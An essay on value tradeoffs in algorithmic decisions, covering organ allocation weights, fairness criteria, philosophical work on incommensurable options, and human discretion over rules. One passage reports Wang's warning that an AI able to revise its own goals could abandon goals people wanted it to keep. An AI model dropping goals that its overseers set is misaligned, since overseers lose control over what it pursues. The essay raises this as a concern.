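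The researchers ran each policy 20 times on records from 2010 and 2011. They recorded deaths, transport distances, the share of organs that had to be flown, and how much the typical urgency of transplanted patients varied between areas. According to Wang, they simulated hundreds of policies, plotted the frontiers, and left the choice to policymakers.

Some improvements require no sacrifice. When Bertsimas and colleagues replaced MELD with a machine-learned estimate of each patient's risk, simulated deaths fell by 418 a year under the sharing rules then in force. Such a gain would make much of the argument over λ look minor. But *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024* (McDermott and Balfour, 2024) reports advice that simulation is a poor way to compare measures of urgency. The national liver committee decided to keep MELD in the first version of its planned new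 score.

Policymakers did reach a decision for lungs. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues worked with the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system. The lung score is a weighted sum of factors including a patient's expected survival with and without a transplant, the distance to the donor, and whether the patient is a child. The researchers simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, trained a faster model to predict the results, and used it to find the policies with the fewest waiting-list deaths at each transport distance.

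The results left less to argue about. An informal analysis had suggested that children needed a weight of 30 percent to get the highest possible priority, but their transplant rate levelled off once the weight reached 15 to 20 percent, and the committee chose 20. The committee also gave a weight of 10 percent to placement efficiency, which mostly reflects distance. At lower weights, organs travelled further but few additional patients survived the wait.

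A bend in a curve shows where further progress starts to require a larger sacrifice, but not whether that sacrifice is too large. In the invented example, B sits at a bend, yet someone who would accept 50 deaths per point should still go on to C. The transplant curve also depended on value judgments, and different ones could have moved its bend. The committee had asked for equal weight on urgency and on survival after the transplant, and the researchers excluded policies that would widen the disparities between patients of different blood types or heights.

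The policy took effect in March 2023 and was projected to reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 percent. Papalexopoulos and colleagues warned that the simulator assumes hospitals will keep accepting and refusing organs as they did before. More lungs have since gone to patients outside the order that the score sets, and HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees the network, announced a public consultation on revising the policy. In 2026 the network's board also made emergency changes to the lung score. These developments do not prove that the committee chose the wrong weights, but a frontier based on inaccurate predictions can misstate the available options.

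The liver committee had planned to work in the opposite order, first stating the outcomes it wanted and then having the software find weights to produce them. This seems better, since most people can form a view on deaths and travel distances more easily than on whether urgency deserves 25 or 30 percent of a score. But according to the committee's July 2025 meeting summary, HRSA had told it to pause. The agency explained in *Modernization in Action* that it wanted the network to deal first with organs allocated out of order.

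People also make normative choices about which policies to include in the search. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that merging regional waiting lists wastes fewer organs, but that treating all patients alike can take so many organs from donor-rich regions that those regions end up worse off. Okada therefore considers only policies that leave every region about as well off as it was. This restriction may be the only way to get donor-rich regions to join, but it protects an advantage that other patients could reasonably call unfair.

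### Weights that engineers tune

A self-driving car also relies on a weighted sum. Many times a second, its planning software compares possible paths and picks the one with the lowest total cost. As Wang describes it, the cost function typically combines safety, comfort, progress, energy use and staying in the centre of the lane. Engineers run the car through test scenarios and adjust the weights until it drives reliably in varied conditions.

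Mathematically, these weights are the same sort of number as λ. When a car overtakes a cyclist, a higher weight on keeping to the centre of the lane brings it closer to the bicycle, and a higher weight on progress makes it less likely to wait behind. Both affect how much risk the cyclist bears for the passengers' convenience. Wang says nobody presents the weights as a defensible judgment about how to share out risk, although some writers think this routine distribution of risk is the main ethical issue in self-driving.

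Tuning weights for performance is sensible when they balance comfort against energy use, where little is at stake, but it is harder to defend when they shift danger from one person to another. The transplant network publishes its proposals and invites comments from patients and surgeons, but a cyclist has no comparable way to learn that a weight exists or object to it.

### Tools for choosing a fairness criterion

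Several researchers have tried to narrow the choice or make it more orderly. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) offer a decision tree, the Fairness Compass, whose questions lead the user to a single fairness criterion. The questions include whether the organisation has a policy of boosting disadvantaged groups, whether a difference in base rates is a fact the system should reflect or an injustice it should correct, and which mistakes matter more. They suggest that when the system's output leads to a punishment, fairness often depends on what share of the flagged people deserve it. When the output leads to help, it often depends on what share of the eligible people receive it.

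The tree puts the questions in a useful order and leaves a record of the answers, which critics can then challenge. But most of the answers are normative choices, so the tool works only for people who have already made them. It also relies on each criterion having the effects its name suggests. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) gives the example of a well-meaning bank that wants to widen access to credit. The tree recommends approving the same proportion of applicants from each group. Earlier research had found that this can lead the bank to give more unaffordable loans to the disadvantaged group, whose members then default and end up poorer. Different answers would have led to a criterion that avoids this harm, under which people who cannot afford a loan are equally likely to get one whichever group they belong to. The bank could have given either set of answers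 with good intentions, and nothing in the tree would have alerted it to the mistake.

Buijsman proposes adopting a theory of justice, and uses that of John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. A lender would identify the most vulnerable group of applicants and concentrate on the criterion that affects them most. This guides the choice, but only for those who accept Rawls's theory. Buijsman also considers scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. He doubts that this helps, because choosing between moral theories may be harder than deciding which mistakes a bank should avoid.

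Other researchers try to satisfy several criteria approximately, as Hsu and colleagues did by setting a tolerance for each. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, train many versions of a model and map the frontier between accuracy and several fairness criteria. People then choose which criteria matter, consider what could go wrong and assign the final weights. Robertson and colleagues warn, for example, that a university could equalise admission rates by accepting underqualified students from a disadvantaged group. If those students then struggle, their results may seem to confirm the prejudice that the policy was meant to counter. Setting weights sensibly requires foreseeing such effects, but Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely studied most of them.

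### When the tradeoff is only in the model

The bank mistook a property of its model for the social good it cared about. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, thinks this mistake is common. A tradeoff between two properties of a model, such as accuracy and a fairness criterion, need not be a tradeoff between two social values.

Requiring a model to meet a fairness criterion cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, because it leaves developers fewer models to choose from. But many models usually predict about equally well and differ in how they treat groups, so the loss of accuracy may be close to zero. Decisions may also improve even when measured accuracy falls. One American health programme looked for patients with severe needs by predicting how much their care would cost. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model that predicted spending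 less accurately could have been both fairer and better at finding sick people. Fazelpour adds that a less accurate model can improve a doctor's decisions if the doctor understands it well enough to know when to ignore it. An update that makes a model more accurate overall may still add errors in the cases where staff had learned to trust it.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, goes further and denies that there is any general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy always depends on which outcome someone chose to predict. That seems right about tradeoffs in general, but a particular hospital that has chosen its outcome well may still face a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Fazelpour accepts that tensions between values remain and that a closer look often reveals new ones.

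The warning applies less to livers, where the frontier is drawn between deaths and access to treatment rather than between properties of a model. But a regional gap is only an indirect measure of how equal access is. Bertsimas and colleagues measured how sick patients were when they received a liver in different areas. The committee planned, as McDermott and Balfour describe, to count how often patients from each region appeared among the top ten candidates for an organ, relative to their time on the waiting list. A policy could do better on one measure and worse on the other.

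### Weighing the consequences directly

If fairness criteria are unreliable stand-ins, one could set them aside and look at what happens to people. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Designing equitable algorithms*, using diabetes screening as an example. Drawing on earlier research, they assume that screening does the typical patient more good than harm when the risk of diabetes is above 1.5 percent. With that threshold for everyone, their model misses 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with diabetes.

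To bring both figures to 0.7 percent, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9 percent and Asian patients only above 2.5 percent. Some low-risk white patients would then spend time and money on a test that was not worth it for them, and some Asian patients would miss a test that would have helped. Equalising the error rates makes people in both groups worse off. Hiding race from the model also does harm, because nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from. Some people think it wrong in principle to use race in medicine, or fear that it encourages false beliefs about biology. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take these objections seriously, but want those who raise them to acknowledge the harm to patients.

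This is a strong argument against applying a criterion without checking whom it helps. The example also favours the argument, because the patient who bears the burden of screening also gets the benefit, and testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested. In pretrial detention, the defendant bears the burden and other people get the benefit.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an imaginary city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. Its Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. The researchers calculated the best result for each way of dividing the rides.

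| Share of rides offered to Black residents | Black residents who avoid jail | White residents who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Going from 30 to 50 percent keeps 135 more Black residents out of jail, but 20 fewer people avoid jail overall. Going from 50 to 70 percent keeps another 75 Black residents out and lowers the overall number by a further 90. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that there is no correct choice even when all these consequences are known.

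Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose from five options. The even split was the most popular, many people wanted to give Black residents a larger share, and only 19 percent chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The average share chosen for Black residents was 55 percent, which was not one of the options. The researchers regard such polls as only one input to a decision and admit that it is hard to say whom to ask.

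The transplant network has tried something similar on a larger scale. OPTN's *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines* invited the public to take part in an exercise using the Analytical Hierarchy Process, which asks people to compare factors in pairs and converts their answers into weights. This technique assumes that people can judge importance in the abstract, but "urgency matters three times as much as distance" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much urgency and how many miles. The poll about court rides avoided this problem by showing people the results of each choice.

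*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* expresses doubt that public preferences alone can settle such questions, and suggests that policymakers openly balance or rank the competing values. With a ranking, they don't have to decide how much of one value to give up for another, but a strict ranking has extreme results. The committee in the invented example could never choose B by strictly ranking lives and regional equality. It would choose C if equality always came first, even if 10,000 more people would die than under B, and A if lives always came first, however wide the gap between regions.

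Even when people answer sincerely and are well informed, their answers still have to be combined, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose 60 percent of the public would accept up to 2 deaths to narrow the regional gap by a point, and 40 percent would accept up to 50. A would win a majority vote, but the average answer is about 21 deaths a point, which favors B.

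## Can values be too different to put on one scale?

Many philosophers doubt that there is always a right number of deaths to accept for a narrower regional gap, though people who disagree about the number may still agree that one exists. These philosophers think that some options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A choice between such options is a *hard choice*, because the values at stake would make it hard even for someone with all the facts. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern debate to a 1958 lecture by Isaiah Berlin, who suggested that different kinds of liberty may clash without any common measure between them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the debate its present form in the 1980s, with a test for telling incommensurable options from equal ones.

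### The small-improvement argument

The usual example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, a student in occupied France had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying at home with his mother, who had already lost another son. Suppose that after long thought he concludes that neither choice is better, and then learns of a slightly safer route to England. The argument has five steps:

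1. Leaving is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Leaving by the safer route is better than leaving by the original one.
3. Leaving by the safer route is still not better than staying.
4. If leaving and staying were equally good, anything better than leaving would also be better than staying. The safer route would then be better than staying, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
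5. Leaving is therefore not better than staying, not worse, and not equally good.

Step 4 is easiest to see with money. Someone who cares only about cash will be indifferent between two envelopes that each contain £100, but will prefer one if it contains an extra £1. The safer route does not settle the student's choice in this way. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose version of the argument this follows, requires in *Hard Choices* (2017) that every comparison concern the same thing, such as what the student has most reason to do. Otherwise the safer route might be better for his safety but no better as a way of doing his duty, and the argument would only seem to work because the question had changed halfway through.

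A large enough improvement would decide the matter, for instance if the student's arrival in England would end the war. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, studies the cases in between by holding one option fixed and varying the other. Suppose you are choosing between an adventurous career and a secure one, and the secure one's salary can vary. At £200,000 a year the secure career is better, and at £15,000 it is worse. If one career always had to be better unless the two were equal, there could be at most one salary at which neither was better, because another pound would make the secure career better. But many people would find a wide range of such salaries.

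This matters for optimisation because it violates *completeness*, the assumption that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. A utility function gives each option a number, so that one option is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. Any two numbers can be compared this way, so a utility function can exist only if the ranking of options is complete, and the student's is not. Since neither leaving nor staying is better, both would need the same number, say 10. The safer route would need a higher number than the original one, say 10.1. But then it would also rank above staying, which the student denies. Any other choice of numbers leads to the same problem.

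The same test works on the invented liver policies. Policy A had 1,000 deaths and a regional gap of 10 points, and policy B had 1,020 deaths and a gap of 6. A committee might be torn between them because it would accept exactly 5 more deaths for each point the gap narrows. It should then prefer a version of A with 999 deaths to B. If it is still torn, its weight cannot be 5 deaths per point. No other weight can explain its hesitation either, because the committee would have favoured A from the start if the weight were lower and B if it were higher.

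### Why neither option seems better

Perhaps the student doesn't know how the options compare. Someone looking at two distant towers may be unable to tell which is taller, even after a builder adds a brick to one of them, though both towers have definite heights. On this view, the student goes wrong at step 1, when he moves from "I cannot see that either is better" to "neither is better".

Chang replies that hard choices also arise when there is nothing left to find out. Suppose you are choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. Your judgment largely settles what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you might not know. Chang makes the same argument about choosing between a week of severe pain and a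 year of moderate headaches.

She allows for small errors of taste, and suggests adding more cream until the pie is definitely better than it was. This does not quite answer the objection, because people may compare pie with pie accurately and pie with sorbet only roughly. An improvement can then be obvious in the first comparison and too small to notice in the second. The ignorance view is still consistent with the example, but only if there are facts about which dessert tastes better to you that you cannot discover by tasting both.

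Raz concludes that the options are incomparable, so no ranking holds between them, but he does not think this makes the choice irrational. In an example that Chang discusses, someone has to choose between a pear and a banana and wants the pear. For Raz, wanting the pear makes it reasonable to take it without making it the better fruit. Chang objects that if the desire is relevant, it should already have counted in the comparison, and bringing it in afterwards counts it twice. If it is not relevant, she argues, relying on it changes the question. She concludes that choosing between incomparable options lies outside reason. That seems too strong, because the student has good reasons to leave and no decisive reason not to, and most people would think that enough for a reasonable choice.

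Chang herself thinks that hard options can be compared, but that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. When one option is better, the difference in value favours it. When options are equal, there is no difference. When they are on a par, there is a difference but it favours neither, just as two towns can be some distance apart without either ranking higher. Chang thinks this happens when options are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. For example, one student essay may be original but undeveloped and another solid but derivative, and both may deserve a B.

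Unlike equality, parity does not always carry over from one pair to the next. Pie with cream is on a par with sorbet, and sorbet is on a par with plain pie, yet pie with cream is better than plain pie. Chang uses the word "incommensurable" more narrowly than most philosophers in this debate, for things that have no common unit of measurement. She points out that a choice can be easy without one. Nobody has a unit for both apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's life.

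Broome thinks the explanation is vagueness, of the kind that makes it unclear whether a reddish-orange patch is red. His argument starts from the edges of the band of salaries. It seems absurd that the secure career stops being better at an exact salary, so the edges must be blurred. Now suppose that inside the band it is definitely false that either career is better. At a salary near the blurred top edge, it is then false that the adventurous career is better, but neither true nor false that the secure one is. This gives the secure career an advantage, and Broome holds that any such advantage is enough to make it better. The salary therefore belongs above the band, which makes the edge sharp and contradicts the starting point.

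Broome calls the last step the collapsing principle and supports it with a story about Canberra, where officials name each new suburb after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose the last two candidates are Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was, the officials should obviously choose Exe. Broome infers that the band can have blurred edges only if all of it is vague, so that no claim within it about which career is better is true or false.

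Critics dispute the collapsing principle, and it does seem strange to count it in a career's favour that a claim about it is not quite false. Broome (2022), in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, calls two general arguments for the vagueness view inconclusive and adds a third, based on how people should act when neither option is better. Chang objects that anyone may settle a vague matter by stipulation, as a school might decide that "tall" means over 180 centimetres, but the student cannot settle his dilemma by defining "better" more precisely. A defender of the vagueness view could answer that a definition can be vague and still matter a great deal, as the definition of death does.

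### What to do when neither is better

Each explanation has different implications for a machine that must report on the options and for a person who must choose between them.

| Explanation | What a machine could report | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Its best estimate, and how uncertain it is | Seek more information, then follow the best estimate |
| Incomparability | That it has no ranking | Take either option for a good reason, though not a decisive one |
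| Vagueness | That the ranking depends on where someone draws a line | Draw the line, knowing that it could have gone elsewhere |
| Parity | That the choice is hard | Commit to an option or drift into one |

For Chang, to commit is to put one's will behind some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy. She argues that this creates a new reason, so philosophy may become the best choice for someone who has committed to it, although law would have been best had they committed to financial security. People who drift choose an option without committing to it, perhaps because it is safe or will please their parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters," she writes. She does not consider drifting irrational, because the reasons that existed beforehand did not favour either option.

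The student could also toss a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that the options themselves never make this permissible in a hard choice, but that it is always permissible when the options are uncertain, incomparable or vague. Both claims are doubtful. A doctor who thinks that one drug is 80 percent likely to work better than another should prescribe it, even though the outcome is uncertain. And if someone may rationally drift into law to please their parents, it is not obvious why they may not let a coin decide. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren raise the possibility that a robot could treat every option in a hard choice as good enough and pick one. This is surely the sensible policy for a delivery robot choosing between two routes.

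### The case for using one scale anyway

An advocate of optimisation can accept that the student feels torn and still defend the single scale. The student will either leave or stay, and his choice will show how he weighs his country against his mother. Economists call this *revealed preference*. The official who chose liver policy B acted as if *w* were between 5 and 40, and a few more decisions would narrow the range. On this view, the tradeoff is unavoidable, and refusing to state it only hides it.

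A choice does not always reveal a ranking. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) imagines Alice, who chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. A standard economic model infers that she finds the pie at least as good, and predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet at other times. If she finds the desserts on a par, she may have the sorbet tomorrow without changing her mind about anything. Goodman also cites behavioural research in which people's preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose between options or to price them, which suggests that the questions partly created the preferences. Some weight will always fit a single decision, but that does not show that the weight guided or justified it.

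The advocate can reply that people without a complete ranking are easy to exploit. Suppose an agency swaps the version of policy A with 999 deaths for B, which it regards as neither better nor worse. Later it swaps B for the original A, which it also regards as neither better nor worse than B. It has now accepted an extra death and gained nothing. If someone charged a fee for each swap, the agency would lose money as well. An agency with a fixed weight would never make both swaps.

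An incomplete ranking permits these swaps but does not require them. The agency can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. Decision theorists have developed policies of this kind, in which a person's earlier choices constrain later ones. The drawback is that two agencies with the same options may choose differently because of what each did before. This is common in ordinary life, though it bothers some theorists. For example, a town that has already built tram lines may reasonably extend them, while a similar town without any buys buses.

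A computer must still eventually act on one option, so the problem of arbitrary choice remains. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of fixed values in AI, argues that a system with several policies on its Pareto frontier can select one only by using a hidden weight, breaking the tie arbitrarily, or asking a person each time, and that asking is impractical on a large scale. Replacing numbers with written principles does not help, because something must still decide which principle takes priority. The paper treats an arbitrary tie-break as giving up on human values. This is a mistake when every remaining option is acceptable, as with the delivery routes, but it is more plausible when the options distribute serious harms among different people.

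Consistency also matters more when a choice affects other people. Two defendants with identical records might appear before different judges, both of whom find release and detention on a par. One judge commits to liberty and releases the first defendant, while the other commits to public safety and jails the second. Neither judge has necessarily made a mistake, but the second defendant is in jail because of which judge heard the case, and courts normally try to prevent that. A published weighting of liberty against public safety would treat both defendants alike, and voters could object to it and change it.

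For courts and transplant lists, this is a good argument for a fixed weight, even if the weight isn't correct in the way a measurement is. A legislature could adopt 20 deaths per point for the sake of equal treatment while admitting that 15 would have been just as reasonable. Officials should take that admission into account when they use the figure. Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that much of the precision in value comparisons is imaginary, and when a patient loses a liver by a tenth of a point, the difference may mean nothing. A lottery among patients with nearly equal scores would be just as consistent and would better reflect what the scores can show.

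### Goodman's limits and Chang's remedy

Goodman thinks that parity sets "hard limits" on AI. Machine-learning systems are trained to improve a single number, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has proposed that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of such a number over time. Goodman argues that this proposal is false if some options are on a par, because no single number can represent them. Parity is also a problem for the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plan to have machines learn what people value by observing their choices. Someone facing a hard choice may have no settled preference until they choose, so the machine would have nothing to discover beforehand.

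Goodman's main example is fairness. He argues that the competing definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one before a system can apply it, and that delegating this decision to a machine would be "unconscionable". The criteria are incompatible, but that does not show that they are on a par. Hedden argued that calibration may be the only one that fairness requires, in which case the choice has a correct answer. Goodman relies on fairness being an essentially contested concept, about which reasonable people will disagree however long they argue. But we would also expect lasting disagreement if there were a right answer that was very hard to find.

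Even if Goodman is right about fairness, the limit on algorithms applies to choosing the definition. Once people have chosen one, a computer can apply it to many cases.

Chang draws a more hopeful conclusion. She thinks engineers should redesign machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people, a design she calls the Parity Framework. She says existing systems can represent uncertainty and some kinds of incomparability, but not parity. A machine built her way could also tell its users that the options are on a par and that somebody has to commit. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she calls this change expensive but necessary if AI is to share human values.

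The interviewer suggested that a machine without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang answered by comparing such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of their choices has to be bad, but a child who always obeys will become the person the parents wanted. This is a serious worry about an app that gives advice on careers or marriage. It is less serious for a transplant list, where the person who commits and the person who lives with the result are usually different people.

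The design would also be difficult to build. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that because parity does not carry over from one pair to the next, a system cannot calculate it from a score for each option. It would need training data about pairs. With 100 job applicants there are 4,950 pairs, and a person might have to judge many of them. Rival theories that keep ordinary rankings and treat the hard cases as vague or uncertain would be much easier to program.

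### Wang's two problems

In *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, an earlier version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) looks more closely than Goodman or Chang at the methods engineers use to pursue several goals. Wang argues that these methods leave machines with an identification problem and a resolution problem.

The identification problem is that an optimiser cannot detect when a choice is hard. A weighted sum gives each option a total, so one option can only be better than, worse than or equal to another, and any small improvement breaks a tie. A search for the Pareto frontier leaves too many options unranked. For example, if one liver policy has 1,100 deaths and a gap of 4 points, and another has 5,000 deaths and a gap of 3.9 points, neither dominates the other, yet hardly anyone would find the choice hard.

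Wang thinks this failure makes machines harder to align with human values in several ways. People will find such a machine's behaviour alien and will have reason not to trust it with these choices. Training on human preferences becomes unreliable, because someone who picks B in a hard choice produces the same data as someone who thinks B is better. And designers who give a system several goals cannot get it to treat conflicts between them as people do.

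Wang objects that Chang's machine, which would halt at a hard choice and wait for a person to commit, is often impractical because many systems have to act too quickly or too often to ask someone. A self-driving car that rated two manoeuvres on a par could not stop in traffic to consult its passenger. Goodman's argument concerns systems that maximise one number, which a frontier search does not do until somebody chooses a point on the frontier. Wang shows that frontier searches also have trouble with hard choices, but for a different reason.

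As a partial solution, Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of optimisers that weigh the goals differently. If they all rank the same option first, the machine chooses it. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose three optimisers compare the liver policies using weights of 2, 20 and 50 deaths per point. The one with the lowest weight ranks A above B, and the other two rank B above A. This split remains when deaths under A fall to 999, which matches the student's reaction to the safer route. Yet all three reject the policy with 5,000 deaths. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test without treating every conflict between goals as hard.

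An engineer could use this method without deciding which philosopher is right. The three weights might be guesses at an unknown correct weight, different ways of making a vague ranking precise, or a rough model of parity. But someone still has to choose the weights. If the designers leave out the optimiser with a weight of 2, the other two both prefer B, and the choice between A and B no longer counts as hard. The machine may treat a question as settled because nobody included an optimiser that weighs things as people with unusual values do.

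The ensemble does not solve the resolution problem. When people face a hard choice, they can deliberate and change their goals. The student might come to see himself mainly as a son, and decide on that basis. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot revise their own goals, so even a machine that recognised a hard choice could only pick arbitrarily. Engineers might one day give machines this ability, but Wang warns that this would involve tradeoffs. A system that could change its goals to resolve a dilemma could also abandon goals people wanted it to keep.

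### Who has to commit?

On Chang's account, the student would create a reason by committing to his mother, so an accurate prediction that he would commit to her could not replace the commitment itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren make a similar point about meetings. Nobody can make a decision on a meeting's behalf in advance, even if everyone knows how the vote will go. If they are right, machines cannot resolve cases of parity on people's behalf, however well they understand them.

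Even if an algorithm cannot settle these tradeoffs, it does not follow that an official should resolve them case by case. The commitments Chang describes are private acts of will that need no recognition from anyone else, and a person may withdraw one a moment later. Patients on a waiting list need a public decision that lasts until someone with authority changes it. A judge's private commitment to public safety may give the judge a reason to detain a defendant, but it is hard to see why the defendant should accept it as a reason to be in jail. Legislation seems a better model than personal commitment for decisions like these, and once a legislature has chosen, a computer can apply its choice to each case.

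The other explanations give even less support to leaving the choice with the official. If one option is better but we don't know which, the decision should go to whoever estimates best, which may be a machine. If it is vague whether one option is better, someone has to draw a line, as legislators do when they set a voting age, and letting each official draw it differently would defeat its purpose. If the options are incomparable, either is acceptable, and a fair procedure for choosing may matter more than who carries it out. On every view except ignorance, the facts and values leave the choice open and someone has to make it, but that person's will is a source of reasons only if the options are on a par.

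Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can commit in advance for a robot. A robot programmed always to prefer P to R will no longer treat the choice between them as hard, and its designers may have had no right to settle the matter. A legislature is better placed, because its job is to decide such things in advance. But their other objection applies to legislatures too. A commitment to P over R does not settle what to do when an improved version of R comes along. Suppose the liver committee has committed to B over A, and a new surgical technique then cuts the deaths under A from 1,000 to 970, while B still has 1,020. Keeping B now means accepting 50 more deaths than under A, instead of 20, for a gap that is 4 points narrower. The committee never considered that tradeoff, so somebody has to decide whether its commitment still holds.

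## When should a correctly applied rule be set aside?

The liver committee could not account for the new surgical technique because nobody knew of it when the committee made its choice. All rule-makers run this risk, and Aristotle's *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* from the fourth century BC, explains why they cannot avoid it. A law has to use general terms, but some matters do not allow a correct general statement. The legislator therefore writes a rule that suits most cases, knowing that it will not suit them all. Aristotle attributes this difficulty to the variety of human affairs and blames neither the law nor its author. He says a judge should decide an exceptional case as the legislator would have if present.

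*Equity*, in Aristotle's sense, corrects a general rule where it produces injustice in a particular case. He compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone. *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice* explains that he regards legal justice as the kind of justice suited to law, and that legal justice can fall short of justice in the full sense. A judge who corrects the rule is therefore doing justice rather than setting it aside out of mercy.

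### Unclear rules and clear rules that misfire

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, because the rule-makers were not thinking about toys. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. Words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. Careful drafting cannot remove the fringe, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. To settle the toy car's case, someone has to weigh the child's pleasure against other visitors' peace, and Hart thought that judges in this position have real discretion.

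Aristotle's problem is different because the ban clearly covers an ambulance, yet keeping it out while a jogger has a heart attack would be absurd. An official can admit the toy car by interpreting "vehicle" to exclude it, but can admit the ambulance only by departing from what the word means. If a program applies the ban, its programmer has to interpret the rule, and one who defines a vehicle as anything with a motor has banned the toy car, perhaps without noticing.

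Dworkin, who held that principles still bind judges after the rules run out, pointed to an 1889 case in which a New York court refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid under the statute. The judges relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, while principles have a "dimension of weight", as Buyl and colleagues quote him. This principle can be outweighed, since someone who trespasses on a path for long enough may gain a legal right to use it. Judges have to weigh principles against each other, and they can do so well or badly. A follower of Hart may reply that weighing principles without a fixed measure looks very much like discretion.

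### Officials who adapt policy to people

Caseworkers, teachers and police officers, rather than courts, deal with most cases that fit a rule badly. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats and argued in 1980 that they make policy as well as carry it out. Their clients' situations are too varied for any manual to cover, their instructions conflict, and they have too little time. They bend the rules for some people and develop shortcuts for the rest, and these habits become the policy the public experiences. Lipsky thought this sometimes served clients badly, since overloaded officials may favour the people most likely to succeed and leave others waiting.

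Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, study such a conflict in services for homeless people. Official policy gives a scarce place in transitional housing to the most vulnerable household, but evaluations often focus on how many households stay housed, which favours those who would benefit most. Caseworkers can override the policy only a limited number of times, because places are few and managers are watching. In the researchers' model, a caseworker should use an override only if it does at least as much good now as it is expected to do later. For example, if two cases remain, the caseworker has one override left, and half of all cases offer a gain, worth 10 on average, then saving the override for the second case is worth 5. The caseworker should therefore use it on the first case only if the gain is at least 5.

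Records from St. Louis show that caseworkers made more overrides in favour of a type of housing when recent departures had freed places in it. They also made more on Mondays and early in the financial year, though Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain this. Filling a free place is sensible, but a family that arrives on a Thursday may need an exception as much as one that arrives on a Monday, and nothing in Aristotle's argument justifies treating them differently.

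Reuben Binns, who studies algorithmic fairness and data protection, bases a moral argument for human review on individual justice, the idea that officials should judge people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about others who resemble them. A statistical model cannot do this because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, whatever else is true of them. A human reviewer can consider facts the database has no field for, or accept a kind of reason the designers never thought of.

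Peng and Simard-Halm (2020) make a similar case for judges in *The Perils of Objectivity*. They think judges should consider how far a defendant is to blame and what disadvantages the defendant has faced. They would improve human discretion instead of trying to eliminate it. They also acknowledge that some judges' biases are bigoted, and that wide discretion over rehabilitation has led to unequal sentences for minority groups.

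People generalise as well. A judge who trusts a defendant for having a steady job relies on a belief about people with steady jobs. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all decisions about individuals depend on such generalisations, which makes individual justice a matter of degree. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that human judgment differs in kind from a model's. A more modest version of Binns's argument is still persuasive, since an official can respond to a relevant fact that nobody anticipated.

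### Three grounds for an override

Sometimes the system lacks a decisive fact. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula may put the chance at 90 percent, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. This override corrects a prediction without changing the goal, so it involves no normative choice. Meehl and two colleagues later warned that clinicians find too many such exceptions. Evidence is needed to determine how often officials' overrides help.

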